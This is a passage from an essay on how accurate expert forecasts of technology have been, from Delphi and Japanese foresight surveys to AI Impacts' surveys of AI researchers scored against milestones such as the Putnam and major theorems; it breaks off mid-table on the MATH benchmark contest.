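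Inside knowledge is therefore most useful for forecasting what a company's own systems will be able to do in the next year or so, and much less useful when the outcome depends on hospitals, regulators, employers or passengers. Altman had excellent information about the abilities of OpenAI's next models but still misjudged how many office jobs they would eliminate.

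## In other technologies, do experts judge "whether" better than "when"?

Famous forecasts are a biased sample, so researchers who study other technologies often take a whole list of old forecasts and count how many came true. The forecasts cover topics as varied as hotel bookings and laser weapons.

In several of these counts, experts do fairly well at predicting whether something will happen when judges give credit for partial success. They do much worse when they also have to get the date right. But very few researchers have scored the same forecasts on both questions, so part of the difference may come from scoring methods.

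### The Delphi method

Many of the lists come from surveys that use the Delphi method, in which a group of experts answers the same questions several times without meeting. The answers are anonymous, and before each new round the organisers show everyone a summary of the previous round's answers. Researchers at RAND developed the method to avoid the usual faults of committees, where a persuasive speaker can win support for a weak argument and members hesitate to abandon an opinion they have stated in public.

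Gordon and Helmer (1964), in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, used it to look up to fifty years ahead. They approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire, about half of them RAND staff or consultants. There were six panels, on subjects such as automation, space and future weapons, and each panel answered four questionnaires about two months apart. The panel on scientific breakthroughs worked like this:

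1. The experts named inventions that they thought were both urgently needed and feasible within fifty years. The organisers condensed the answers into 49 items.
2. For each item, the experts said how likely it was to arrive in each of several periods. From this the organisers worked out the year by which each expert gave it an even chance.
3. The organisers announced that the panel broadly agreed on ten items and invited objections. For 17 others they showed how far apart the answers were, and asked anyone with an unusually early or late date to explain it.
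4. They repeated the third step with the items that were still unsettled.

One unsettled item was chemical control over heredity. The median expert gave it an even chance of happening by 1993, but the middle half of the answers ran from 1982 to 2033. The organisers told the panel that its members generally agreed it would happen but disagreed about when. In the next round, the median moved to 2000 and the range narrowed to 1989–2015. Some of the narrowing may have come from clearer wording, because the question now asked about correcting hereditary defects through molecular engineering.

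The panel was right that this would happen. Whether it was right about the date depends on which event counts as fulfilling the prediction. Doctors first tried gene therapy on a patient with an inherited disease in 1990, and regulators first approved a medicine that edits patients' genes in 2023.

Agreement among experts is not evidence that they are right. Some people change their answers because they have heard a better argument, and others because they don't want to stand out. In *Delphi Assessment*, a critique that RAND itself published, Sackman (1974) concluded that conventional Delphi was unreliable and that nobody had scientifically validated it. Gordon and Helmer had not claimed that their predictions were reliable, only that they were better than casual guesses.

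### What changes when experts answer twice

Delphi surveys do show which answers experts are most likely to change. In *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, Yokoo and Koshiba compared the two rounds of a large Japanese survey and found that dates were the answers that changed noticeably. The median date moved for about 20% of the topics, usually two or three years later. The spread of dates shrank to around five years for about half of the topics. The changes were largest for distant events and for questions about when society would adopt something.

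Parenté and colleagues (1984) asked people whether various newsworthy events would happen and, if so, when. Asking again made the dates more accurate, but not the judgements about whether the events would happen. In a further experiment, they found that the improvement came from answering a second time and did not depend on seeing the rest of the group's answers. So first answers about when something will happen seem to leave more room for improvement than first answers about whether it will, at least over the short periods such an experiment can cover.

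A longer follow-up checked predictions about mental health care that a Delphi panel made in 1981. The panel predicted that nine of 18 possible developments would occur and the other nine would not. Thirty years later, 13 of the 18 predictions (72%) had proved right. Someone guessing by coin toss would do at least that well about one time in 20, so the panel probably knew something, but 18 predictions are too few to tell how much.

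### Fifty years of Japanese surveys

Japan has the longest series of technology forecasts. Its government has surveyed experts about every five years since 1971, asking how important each of several hundred possible developments is and when it will happen. The 12th survey covers some 836 topics up to 2055, according to *第12回科学技術予測調査（デルファイ調査・第１回アンケート）へのご協力のお願い* (2024), an invitation to take part from NISTEP, the government institute that now runs the surveys.

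*Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011) reviewed the first five surveys, which grew from 644 topics in 1971 to 1,149 in 1992 and each drew between about 1,300 and 2,500 replies. Expert panels judged that about 70% of the topics had come true at least partly by 2009. The successes include several ideas that people now associate with the internet. In 1971, for example, the experts expected direct access to overseas databanks by 1987 and a worldwide network for booking transport and hotels by 1980.

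Most of that 70% consists of forecasts that came true only partly. *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011), by the Japanese research institute 未来工学研究所, reports how each survey's forecasts had turned out about twenty years later.

| Survey | Year of review | Fully true | Partly true | Not true | Fully or partly true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% | 64% |
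| 1977 | 1994 | 21% | 63% | 16% | 84% |
| 1982 | 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% | 71% |
| 1987 | 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% | 71% |
| 1992 | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% | 68% |

The experts of 1992 did slightly better than those of 1971 if partial success counts, but only about a third as well if it doesn't. The institute thinks one reason is that the share of topics about wide use rose from 19% to 27% in later surveys. Technologies spread gradually, so reviewers of such topics often choose "partly".

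The "partly true" category is also broad. 未来工学研究所's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023) describes a later review of surveys from the 1990s. In that review, a topic could count as partly true if some of its elements had come about, or if its definition was unclear but something of the kind existed. Reviewers looked for evidence on 1,596 topics in press releases and news reports before asking experts. This review too found that about 70% had come true fully or partly.

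It is also hard to judge forecasts that look thirty years ahead after only twenty years. A topic marked "not true" may not have been due yet, and one marked "true" may have been ten years late. Over the longer period Yokoo covers, more of the topics came fully true as the years passed, but about 30% stayed unrealised however long the reviewers waited. Delay explains why many topics were only partly true after twenty years, but it doesn't seem to explain that 30%.

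Even those failures don't all mean that the technology was infeasible. In about 30% of the failed cases from the 1987 and 1992 surveys, another technology had made the topic unnecessary. One example is the 1992 forecast that an international network of ISDN, a digital telephone system, would reach almost every country by 2004. Other topics, such as programming computers by voice, failed because hardly anyone wanted them.

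Forecasts could also fail because they were worded too narrowly. In 1971 the experts correctly expected that by 1984 there would be solar cell materials that convert more than 20% of sunlight into electricity. In 1987 and 1992 they expected large cells with the same efficiency made from amorphous silicon, but this did not come true. In the 2009 survey the organisers asked about large, cheap thin-film cells and no longer named the material.

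### How late were the Japanese forecasts?

There is still no figure for the average delay. The reviewers of the first five surveys did not compare predicted years with actual ones, because it was often hard to say exactly when something had happened. Some developments came earlier than predicted and others later.

Preventing cancer from spreading through the body is the clearest case in which the predicted date kept moving. In some surveys, a medical panel and a life-science panel gave different dates for it.

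| Survey | Expected date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1993 | 16 |
| 1982 | 1999 or 2003 | 17 or 21 |
| 1987 | 2002 or 2005 | 15 or 18 |
| 1992 | 2007 or 2011 | 15 or 19 |
| 2009 | 2023 | 14 |

The wording changed slightly over the years, but for three decades the experts thought success was roughly 15 to 20 years away. They may still be right that it can be done. Someone who had read only one of the surveys could not have known how unreliable the predicted date was.

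By contrast, experts became too pessimistic about cloning. In 1971 they expected a method of copying laboratory animals from ordinary body cells by 2000, but by 1997 they didn't expect livestock to be cloned from such cells until 2015. They made the later forecast just before scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in February 1997, so livestock had already been cloned this way. Yokoo blames the practice of reporting the median answer, which hides the forecasts of the few people who expect a breakthrough.

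Like cloning, some other topics came true earlier than the experts expected. Among topics they expected to come true only after the twenty-year review, 20–30% had already done so at least partly. By the end of 2009, 13 topics from the 1992 survey had come true more than five years early, nine of them in medicine or the life sciences. However, the reviewers marked all 13 as only partly true, and even that looks generous for some of them. One topic was that scientists would explain how human emotion arises in the brain. Another was space tourism around the Earth, which in 2009 was limited to a few very rich people flying on Russian rockets.

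Results also differed by field. NISTEP's *Contribution of Science and Technology to Future Society* (2010) reports that topics in medicine and the environment came true relatively often, and that a fairly high share of those in information technology came true in full. Transport and energy did worse. These fields depend on large, centrally planned projects, and the institute suggests that such plans need frequent revision.

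### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

American forecasters have a weaker record. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions that Americans made in those years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Accuracy was at best weakly related to general technical expertise, and unrelated to expertise in the particular subject. People were also significantly worse at predicting a technology's effects than at predicting the technology itself.

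The best-known list of technology forecasts is in *The Year 2000* (1967), by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank. It names a hundred innovations that Kahn and Wiener considered "very likely" by the end of the century. Richard Albright asked eight judges with backgrounds in industry and universities to mark each one on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What were they thinking?" *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reports that about 45% earned an average mark of "Okay" or better. The highest-rated forecasts included television broadcasts from satellites to homes and the use of computers throughout business, while the lowest-rated included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

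Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the forecasts. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected about that many to come true, which would make them hugely overconfident. His evidence is a second list in the book, of 25 "less likely" innovations, which they gave odds of one in six to five in six. The main hundred should therefore have had better odds than five in six. A milder reading is possible, since Kahn and Wiener also said they were not trying to predict any particular aspect of the future. But even if "very likely" meant only 65%, they were still too confident.

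The 45% figure combines errors about "whether" with errors about "when". The middle mark on Albright's scale was "Not Yet", for something that might still happen, and a forecast whose ratings averaged "Not Yet" counted as a failure. An innovation that arrived in 2003 would therefore count the same as human hibernation, which still hasn't arrived. The book is now 59 years old, so someone could go back to its list and separate the innovations that arrived late from those that never did.

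Albright (2002) found in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* that about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, far more than in any other field. He suggested that forecasters in 1967 could already see computing power growing steadily and its cost falling, which gave them a trend to follow.

### Weapons, and the choice of scoring rule

The most favourable results come from military technology. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, collected 81 statements from the 1990s about what would exist by about 2020. Their five sources included a magazine article, an army research project and a novel by an intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists scored each statement from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). A technology counted as available if a complete system had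 passed its tests, was on sale, or was in at least experimental use in any technologically developed country.

This rule comes close to testing feasibility, because it doesn't require any army to adopt the technology on a large scale. The paper uses it deliberately, on the grounds that armies often wait for a war before they buy. But the same set of marks can produce quite different results.

| What counts as success | Result |
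|---|---|
| The average of all the marks | 76% |
| Statements marked more than half true | 73% |
| Statements marked at least half true | 81% |
| Statements that pointed to a promising direction for research | 89% |

The last rule is too easy to satisfy, because research on a machine can progress for decades without anybody building one that works. Commercial fusion power would satisfy it today. Other choices probably made the forecasters look less accurate. Kott and Perconti removed qualifications, so "it is possible, if research goes well" became a flat statement that the technology would exist. They also published their results in 2018, before the forecasts' deadline.

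As in Albright's study, forecasts about information technology were the most accurate. Statements about sensors, networks and electronic warfare averaged 87%, while those about guns, armour and vehicles averaged 65%. The difference is probably not due to chance.

Kott and Perconti compare their 76% with the much lower accuracy that Fye and colleagues (2013) found for technology forecasts that each named a year. In that study, 38–39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead were right, as were 14% of longer-range ones. The two studies used very different rules, so the gap is weaker evidence than it looks that "whether" is easier to judge than "when". Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as right only if the event happened within 30% of the predicted time, in either direction.

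Suppose somebody predicted in 1995 that a robot scout would appear in 2020, 25 years ahead. Under the stricter rule, the robot had to appear within 7.5 years of 2020, between mid-2012 and mid-2027. If it appeared in 2008, Kott and Perconti would count the forecast as right, but Fye and colleagues would count it as wrong.

Any score for dates depends on how wide the window is. With a window of 100% instead of 30%, the same forecast would be right if the robot appeared at any time from 1995 to 2045, which is almost the same as predicting that it would ever appear. So comparing the experts' 76% success rate on "whether" with their 14% on "when" means little. A fairer comparison would use one set of forecasts and measure how far the experts beat a simple guess on each question, such as saying "yes" to everything. Muehlhauser similarly complains that nobody in 1967 asked other experts how likely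 the hundred innovations on Kahn and Wiener's list were.

### What will energy cost?

Cost forecasts avoid some of these problems. A cost in a given year is a number, so a forecast can be too high or too low, and judges don't have to decide what "partly" means.

Meng and colleagues (2021) compared two ways of forecasting the costs of six energy technologies. One was to ask experts. The other was to extend past trends with a simple formula. Under Wright's law, for example, the cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total amount ever produced doubles:

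cost = *a* × *x*^(−*b*)

Here *x* is total production so far, *a* is the cost of the first unit, and *b* sets how fast the cost falls. If each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, ten doublings reduce it to 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of its original level. The researchers also used a version of Moore's law, under which the cost falls by a fixed percentage every year. They made forecasts using only the data available at various past dates, then compared both these and the experts' forecasts with actual costs in 2019.

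Overall, the formulas did better than the experts, but both underestimated how fast the costs of almost every technology would fall. The researchers think this was probably because government policies and market forces changed the whole energy sector in ways that neither past trends nor the experts' forecasts reflected.

A more recent test showed the opposite error. In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked experts and superforecasters about several technologies and threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the results for 2024.

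| Quantity in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| CO₂ captured directly from the air, in tonnes a year | 320,000 | 600,000 | 10,000 |

Hydrogen cost more than twice what the experts expected. The superforecasters' estimate for direct air capture was 32 times too high, and the experts' was 60 times too high. Both technologies already worked in 2022, so their feasibility was not in doubt. The forecasters misjudged how quickly companies would make hydrogen cheaper and build capture plants. That pace depends heavily on who is willing to pay for the hydrogen and the plants.

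Simple rules did well in the tournament too. On the 38 questions that had resolved, individual forecasters beat neither a rule that predicted no change nor one that extended the current trend. The group's median forecast did better than most of its members, and there was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that many questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which suits such rules.

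### Do experts always expect too much?

Experts erred in different directions across these fields. They expected too much of hydrogen, air capture and cancer treatment, and too little of cloning and, in earlier years, of solar power and other energy technologies. The tournament's forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology and too pessimistic about AI, so a group's general optimism or pessimism doesn't fully explain the errors.

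Lists of expected inventions can't settle the question, because a list of things that "will happen" can be wrong only by predicting too much. Albright found that forecasts about computers were the most accurate ones on Kahn and Wiener's list. Yet Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, argued that in 1966 it was natural to expect far too much progress in materials, transport and medicines, and that electronics was the one large area in which people would have expected too little. Both can be true, because a prediction that businesses will use computers everywhere is marked right even if computers go on to do much more.

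Forecasts about information technology have done better than forecasts about machines, vehicles and power stations in Albright's study and in Kott and Perconti's, and the Japanese results are broadly similar. A new program is cheap to copy, while a new kind of power station needs land, permits and years of construction. But solar panels are physical objects, and they became cheap faster than experts expected, perhaps because factories make them in huge numbers. The pattern is a reason to be more careful with dates for large construction projects, but it is too loose to show how many years to add.

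### Were the experts right when they said "it will not happen"?

These studies are much less informative about claims that something is impossible, because they mostly cover forecasts that something will happen. The Japanese reviewers, for example, counted how many topics came true but did not report how often the people who doubted a topic were right.

Wise is a partial exception, because his collection included predictions that things would stay as they were. Their accuracy did not differ significantly from that of predictions of change. This is some evidence against Clarke's law, which suggests that the doubters would do much worse. But it isn't a direct test, because someone can predict that people will keep using horses without claiming that nobody can build a car.

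The 1981 mental health panel made 18 predictions, nine of which were that a development would not occur. It was right on 13 of the 18 (72%), but that total doesn't show whether it was better at predicting what would happen or what would not. If all five errors were among the nine "will not" predictions, the panel was right every time it said "will" and less than half the time it said "will not". The reverse would produce the same total.

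Kott and Perconti's list includes four predictions that something would not be available. All four came from one author, and Kott and Perconti published no separate scores for them. Two of the four, on laser weapons and electromagnetic guns, contradict predictions by other authors on the list, so one prediction in each pair had to be right. A third, that battlefield networks would not have the capacity to distribute images, was wrong, since soldiers now watch live video from drones.

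Kott and Perconti consider it a more serious limitation that they did not look for technologies that arrived without anyone on their list predicting them. Experts may have dismissed some of these as impossible and never thought of others. To tell the two apart, somebody would have to ask experts which items on a fixed list cannot be done, then check their answers decades later.

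## How well did surveyed AI researchers predict particular milestones?

AI Impacts has asked AI researchers about almost the same list of tasks four times since 2016. The researchers predicted when each task would become feasible, meaning that a leading laboratory could do it within a year if it chose to. Most of the dates they gave in 2016 have now passed, so anyone can compare them with what happened.

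### Who answered, and what they predicted

The organisers invited people who had recently published at leading AI conferences or, from 2023, in one leading journal. According to AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, 352 people answered in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. The fourth survey, in December 2024, had 1,580 respondents, but its results did not come out until September 2026.

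The surveys' response rate fell from 21% in 2016 to 17% in 2022 and 15% in 2023. Larger mailings usually get lower rates, and the 2023 survey went to 18,459 working addresses, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). The organisers paid people about $50 each so that researchers with no special interest in the subject would also reply, which seems to have worked. In 2023 only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when machines would become smarter than people, so most forecasts came from people who build AI but rarely make forecasts about it.

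The 2016 list had 32 tasks, from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel. In 2023 the organisers added seven more, including solving a long-standing mathematical problem. They asked each person about only four tasks but still got about 250 estimates per task.

Half the respondents estimated how many years it would take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of success. In 2016, their median answers for laundry were 2, 5.5 and 10 years. The other half estimated the chance of success by fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead.

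Grace and colleagues combined people's answers by fitting a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points and then averaging the curves. Other analysts take the median answer to each question. A few people who expect a task to take centuries can pull the averaged curve towards later dates but hardly affect a median, so dates from the two methods are not strictly comparable.

### Levermore's score

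Levermore compared the 2016 forecasts with events up to February 2023. Adding up the experts' probabilities by eye, he estimated that they had expected about 9 of the 32 tasks to be done by then, and he judged that 10 had been. Their Brier score was 0.21, slightly better than the 0.25 they would have scored by always saying 50%.

He then tested whether the experts would have done better if they had been more cautious or bolder about every task.

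| Change to every forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times later | 0.27 |
| 1.2 times later | 0.25 |
| None | 0.21 |
| 1.2 times sooner | 0.24 |
| 1.5 times sooner | 0.29 |

(His summary gives 0.26 for the first row.) Both kinds of change made the score worse, so the experts as a group did not clearly expect milestones too early or too late. Levermore concluded that readers who distrusted the experts' longer-range forecasts should trust them slightly more.

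He chose the word "slightly" because his judgments about the tasks were partly subjective, only eight tasks had reached the date by which researchers gave them a 50% chance of being achieved, and skill at five-year forecasts may not carry over to forty-year ones.

Levermore also rounded the forecasts down. If the experts gave a task a 10% chance within 3 years and a 50% chance within 10, he counted that as 10% at the cut-off of 5.5 years, though the experts presumably meant something higher. He thought this unfairly penalised them. It also exaggerated how much worse their forecasts became when moved later. Many tasks had a 10% date of exactly 5 years. Multiplying that by 1.5 gives 7.5 years, which is past the cut-off, so the 10% chance is counted as zero.

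The score covers only the respondents who named years. Those who gave probabilities for fixed dates were often more cautious. For a song good enough to reach the US Top 40, the median respondent who named years expected a 50% chance within 10 years, while the group given fixed dates put the chance within 10 years at 27.5%. Levermore could not score that group in 2023 because the earliest date it was given was 2026.

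### The same questions six years later

The psychiatrist and writer Scott Alexander also compared the 2016 forecasts with events, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, a June 2023 essay in the magazine *Asterisk*. His main list of achieved tasks matches Levermore's but adds writing a good high school history essay, which he dated to 2023, the year the median expert had given. He counted six tasks for which the experts' even-odds date was too early and six for which it was too late, and called their accuracy "mind-boggling".

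He thought much less of the 2022 survey. The organisers had kept the old questions so that they could compare the answers, but AI had already done some of the tasks. A program called Pluribus had beaten top professionals at poker in 2019, yet the experts surveyed in 2022 gave even odds that a program would be able to win the World Series of Poker by 2027.

The poker answer is partly defensible. Pluribus played at a table of six and started each hand with a fresh stack of chips, which is different from winning a tournament against thousands of people. Respondents may also have assumed that nobody would ask about something already achieved. But Alexander found other tasks that this defence does not cover. ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey closed, and judges credited it with five tasks that AI had not yet achieved when the experts answered. The experts' median forecasts for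 those five were between four and ten years.

The experts were also poor at predicting the order in which AI would achieve the tasks. Alexander put the correlation between their predicted order and the actual order at 0.1 to 0.2, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match. They expected AI to beat the best players of the video game *Angry Birds* before it achieved any of the other tasks, but it had still not done so.

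Alexander suspects that many respondents choose a delay that sounds reasonable, whatever the year. If people always say that a fairly hard task is about six years away, and it happens in 2022, those who said so in 2016 will look accurate and those who said so in 2022 will be six years off. Between the two surveys, the predicted date for the median task moved three years later. It would have moved six years if every expert had forecast this way, and not at all if none had and nothing surprising had happened.

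The 2016 answers support his suspicion. For 15 of the 32 tasks, some as different as assembling any LEGO set and writing a hit song, the median date for a 50% chance was exactly ten years away. For proving theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal, the median respondent gave a 10% chance within 10 years, 50% within 50 years and 90% within 90 years, which look more like round numbers than estimates.

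In 2023, after ChatGPT's release, researchers gave earlier dates than in 2022 for 21 of the 32 tasks and later dates for 11. On average, the dates moved one year earlier. But of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compared with the 2016 answers, 15 still had later dates.

### Twelve tasks, ten years on

In 2016 the researchers gave 28 of the 32 tasks an even-odds date within ten years, so those dates had all arrived by the middle of 2026. Levermore's rule allows a laboratory another year to demonstrate what is feasible, so the 15 tasks given ten years should get until 2027. The table covers twelve tasks with reasonably good evidence. "Too early" means the researchers expected the task to be done before it was.

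| Task | Even-odds date given in 2016 | When AI did it | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker at World Series level | 2019 | 2019 | Right |
| Beat the best *Angry Birds* players | 2020 | Not by mid-2023 | At least 3 years too early |
| Beat the best StarCraft players, seeing only the screen | 2021 | No known demonstration | About 5 years too early, or more |
| Fold laundry as well as people | Start of 2022 | Not at human speed by late 2024 | At least 2 years too early |
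| Translate as well as an untrained bilingual person | 2023 | About 2024 | About right |
| Write a good high school history essay | 2023 | 2023 | Right |
| Transcribe speech as well as people | 2026 | 2022 | 4 years too late |
| Write simple Python programs | 2026 | 2021 | 5 years too late |
| Answer open-ended factual questions with web access | 2026 | 2022 | 4 years too late |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2026 | 2020, if 57 games are enough | 6 years too late |
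| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2051 | 2025 | About 26 years too late |
| Prove theorems worthy of top journals | 2066 | 2026 | About 40 years too late |

The forecasts about language and code were mostly too late. The 2016 respondents correctly predicted when AI would write a school essay, but they expected it to write simple Python programs three years after that, and it wrote the programs before the essay. They also treated transcription, programming and question answering as separate problems that researchers would solve one at a time. Between 2020 and 2023, large neural networks trained on enormous amounts of data improved rapidly at all three.

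It is harder to judge the researchers' predictions about office work that depends on language. They expected AI to handle telephone banking as well as human staff by 2022. In August 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed 45 job cuts after its new voice bot failed to reduce staff workload as planned. This suggests that 2022 was too early, although one bank's system is poor evidence of what the best laboratory could build.

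The predictions about games are hard to score because laboratories lost interest in the games. In 2019 DeepMind's program AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active StarCraft players, but it received information directly from the game instead of watching the screen, and it didn't consistently beat the best players. DeepMind then moved on to other work. If it had kept trying, it might have met the survey's full conditions within a year, which would mean that the task was feasible and the researchers were right. The prediction about *Angry Birds* is hard to score for a similar reason, since mostly small university teams have worked on the game.

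The researchers also seem to have been too early in predicting when programs would learn quickly from little practice. They expected that by 2021 a program could beat human novices at half of all Atari games after 20 minutes of play. EfficientZero reached roughly that standard in 2021, but it needed two hours of play. For Go, they gave even odds that by about the end of 2024 a program could beat the best players after practising on only 50,000 games, about as many as a professional plays. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero used 4.9 million games in 2017, and nobody appears to have shown a program that can beat the best players after practising on about 50,000.

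In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 beat the standard human score on all 57 Atari games that researchers normally use. Levermore and Alexander nevertheless both said in 2023 that the task for Atari games as a whole was unachieved, perhaps because Atari's console had hundreds of games. If they are wrong, the surveyed researchers' forecast for this task was six years too late, while their forecasts for other games were too early.

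Laundry folding is better evidence than StarCraft that researchers underestimated a problem, because several companies want to sell robots that can do it. The surveyed researchers gave a 90% chance that AI would match people at folding laundry by 2026. In October 2024, the American company Physical Intelligence showed a robot that took clothes from a dryer and folded them, but much more slowly than a person.

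The researchers also expected that by 2026 AI could produce a song "good enough" to reach the US Top 40. The exact wording matters because a good song can miss the chart if nobody promotes it. In November 2025 an AI-generated country song, "Walk My Walk", reached number one on a Billboard chart of country downloads. This does not prove that AI could reach the Top 40, because a song can lead the country downloads chart with a few thousand sales.

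### Mathematics

The researchers' largest errors were about mathematics. The Putnam competition is an annual exam for North American undergraduates, so hard that the median student often scores close to zero out of 120. In 2016 the median researcher thought AI would need 35 years to match the best entrants, and gave it only a 10% chance of doing so within 15 years. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model, DeepSeekMath-V2, that scored 118 on the 2024 exam, on which the best student had scored 90. The model used a great deal of computation and wasn't tested under the same conditions as the students, but the survey didn't require the conditions to match. AI had taken a little over nine years, about a quarter of the predicted time.

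Surveyed researchers gave even odds that AI would prove theorems worthy of a top journal by 2066. AI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture in May 2026 met this standard, and Daniel Litt, a mathematician who had bet against AI producing a paper worthy of a leading journal, conceded that summer. The milestone may not be fully met, because Levermore labels the task "Prove and generate top theorems" and Paul Erdős, not AI, posed the conjecture. But by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems, so it would be odd to say that the task was still forty years away.

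The median researcher in 2016 did not rule out such theorems by 2026, giving them a 10% chance. The Putnam forecast was a worse miss, because the result came more than five years before the date by which the median researcher gave it even a 10% chance.

By 2022, researchers' forecasts were closer to the truth. According to Alexander's table, their median dates were 2027 for the Putnam and 2037 for the theorems, about two and eleven years too late. Yet they still thought research mathematics was far off compared with other work. In 2023, Grace and colleagues' respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could produce publishable theorems or solve a long-standing open problem.

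The most striking error was in the December 2024 survey. Respondents estimated when AI would solve a long-standing open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, and Todd reports that their median date was about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of the seven Millennium Prize problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one by the time of the survey.

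The researchers had expected AI to take about 29 years to solve a problem on the Clay list, but it solved two within 23 months. In September 2026 it solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions or can break down. In November it proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are distributed.

The survey's definition of "feasible" makes the error slightly larger, because it counts a task as feasible once a laboratory is less than a year from being able to do it. If a laboratory solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, the task was already feasible in September 2025, nine months after the researchers answered.

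A smaller and more varied group did better. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute put a similar question to its standing panel of experts, except that AI could also qualify by substantially helping people to solve the problem. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* gave a 60% chance of this by 2040, but according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of the experts put the chance at about 81% and another quarter at only 30%. Now that the problem has been solved, a forecast of 81% has a squared error of 0.04, compared with 0.49 for a forecast of 30%. But even the confident forecasts allowed up to 15 years for this to happen.

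Todd joined the same panel and gave a 7% chance of AI solving such a problem by the end of 2027, an estimate he now calls "woefully off". He had expected a larger gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new insights. This was a reasonable expectation in 2025. AI systems had done well in competitions, where the organisers know that every problem has a solution a student can find in a few hours. Nobody could be sure that a method trained on such problems would also work on one that mathematicians had failed to solve for a century.

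The respondents to the 2016 survey probably made a simpler mistake, which was to rank the tasks by how hard people find them. They gave 4 years for playing *Angry Birds* and 5.5 for folding a shirt, which almost anyone can do. They gave between 30 and 50 years for winning the Putnam, writing a bestseller or proving an important theorem, which very few people can do. Computers have different strengths from people. A program can practise on millions of mathematical problems and check its own proofs, while a robot has to learn how cloth behaves from slow and expensive experience in the real world.

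### How a good average can hide large errors

Levermore's score of 0.21 looks different when the 32 tasks are separated. The following calculation uses his rounded forecasts and his verdicts.

| Tasks | Forecast for the cut-off date | Achieved? | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, including transcription and Python | 10% | Yes | 6 × 0.81 = 4.86 |
| 7, including laundry and StarCraft | 50% | 3 of 7 | 7 × 0.25 = 1.75 |
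| 14, including translation and LEGO | 10% | No | 14 × 0.01 = 0.14 |
| Poker | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |
| 4, including the Putnam and top theorems | Under 10% | No | Almost 0 |

The errors add up to about 6.8, an average of 0.21 across the 32 tasks. More than 70% of the total came from six tasks that the experts had thought AI was unlikely to manage by that date. Three involved language: transcribing speech, answering open-ended questions, and giving good answers to questions that have no agreed answer. The other three were writing Python, explaining an AI's moves in a game, and turning a video of a scene into one from a different angle.

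The experts also look less skilled when compared with a simple rule than when compared with a forecast of 50% for every task. Someone who knew only that about nine of the 32 tasks would be done, and gave each task a 28% chance (9/32), would have scored 0.22. The experts' knowledge of individual tasks therefore improved on that score by only about 0.01, although Levermore's rounding may have hidden some of their skill.

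To test whether the experts knew which areas would progress fastest, Levermore shuffled their forecasts among the tasks at random, which gave a score of 0.31. He took the difference between this and their actual score as slight evidence that they did. But he shuffled the forecasts only once, and the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27. So the experts' ordering was better than chance, but barely good enough to beat giving every task the same probability.

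Errors in opposite directions also cancel out in a count of achieved tasks. The experts expected about nine tasks to be achieved and ten were, but those ten included only four of the eight tasks they had rated at 50% or more, along with six they had rated much lower. The accurate total would have been little help to a company using the survey to choose between investing in laundry robots and programming tools. Alexander's count of six dates too early and six too late has the same weakness. It is good evidence that the group had no general bias towards optimism or pessimism, but it doesn't show that the dates were accurate, because a forecaster who was five years too early on half the tasks and five years too late on the rest would get the same count.

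A score taken on one date also cannot measure how far off a forecast will turn out to be. In February 2023, AI could not match the best Putnam students or prove important new theorems, and the experts had said it probably would not by then. Those two forecasts therefore scored almost perfectly and improved the average, but they later proved to have the largest errors, about 26 and 40 years.

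## Who best forecast the AI progress of 2021 to 2026?

AI Impacts asks in its surveys when AI will be able to do a task, but people can disagree about whether that has happened. Other organisers ask what score the best AI system will have reached on a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) by a given day, which is easier to check. Since 2021, experts, superforecasters, enthusiasts and the public have made forecasts of this kind.

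### A jump on the last day

In August 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt and his research group at Berkeley started a contest to forecast AI performance on four benchmarks. The entrants came from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. One of the benchmarks was MATH, a set of mathematics competition problems the group compiled. The best AI system solved 6.9% of them, and the forecasters expected this to rise to 12.7% by 30 June 2022. Steinhardt (2022) reported in *AI Forecasting One Year In* that the actual figure was 50.3%.

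| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
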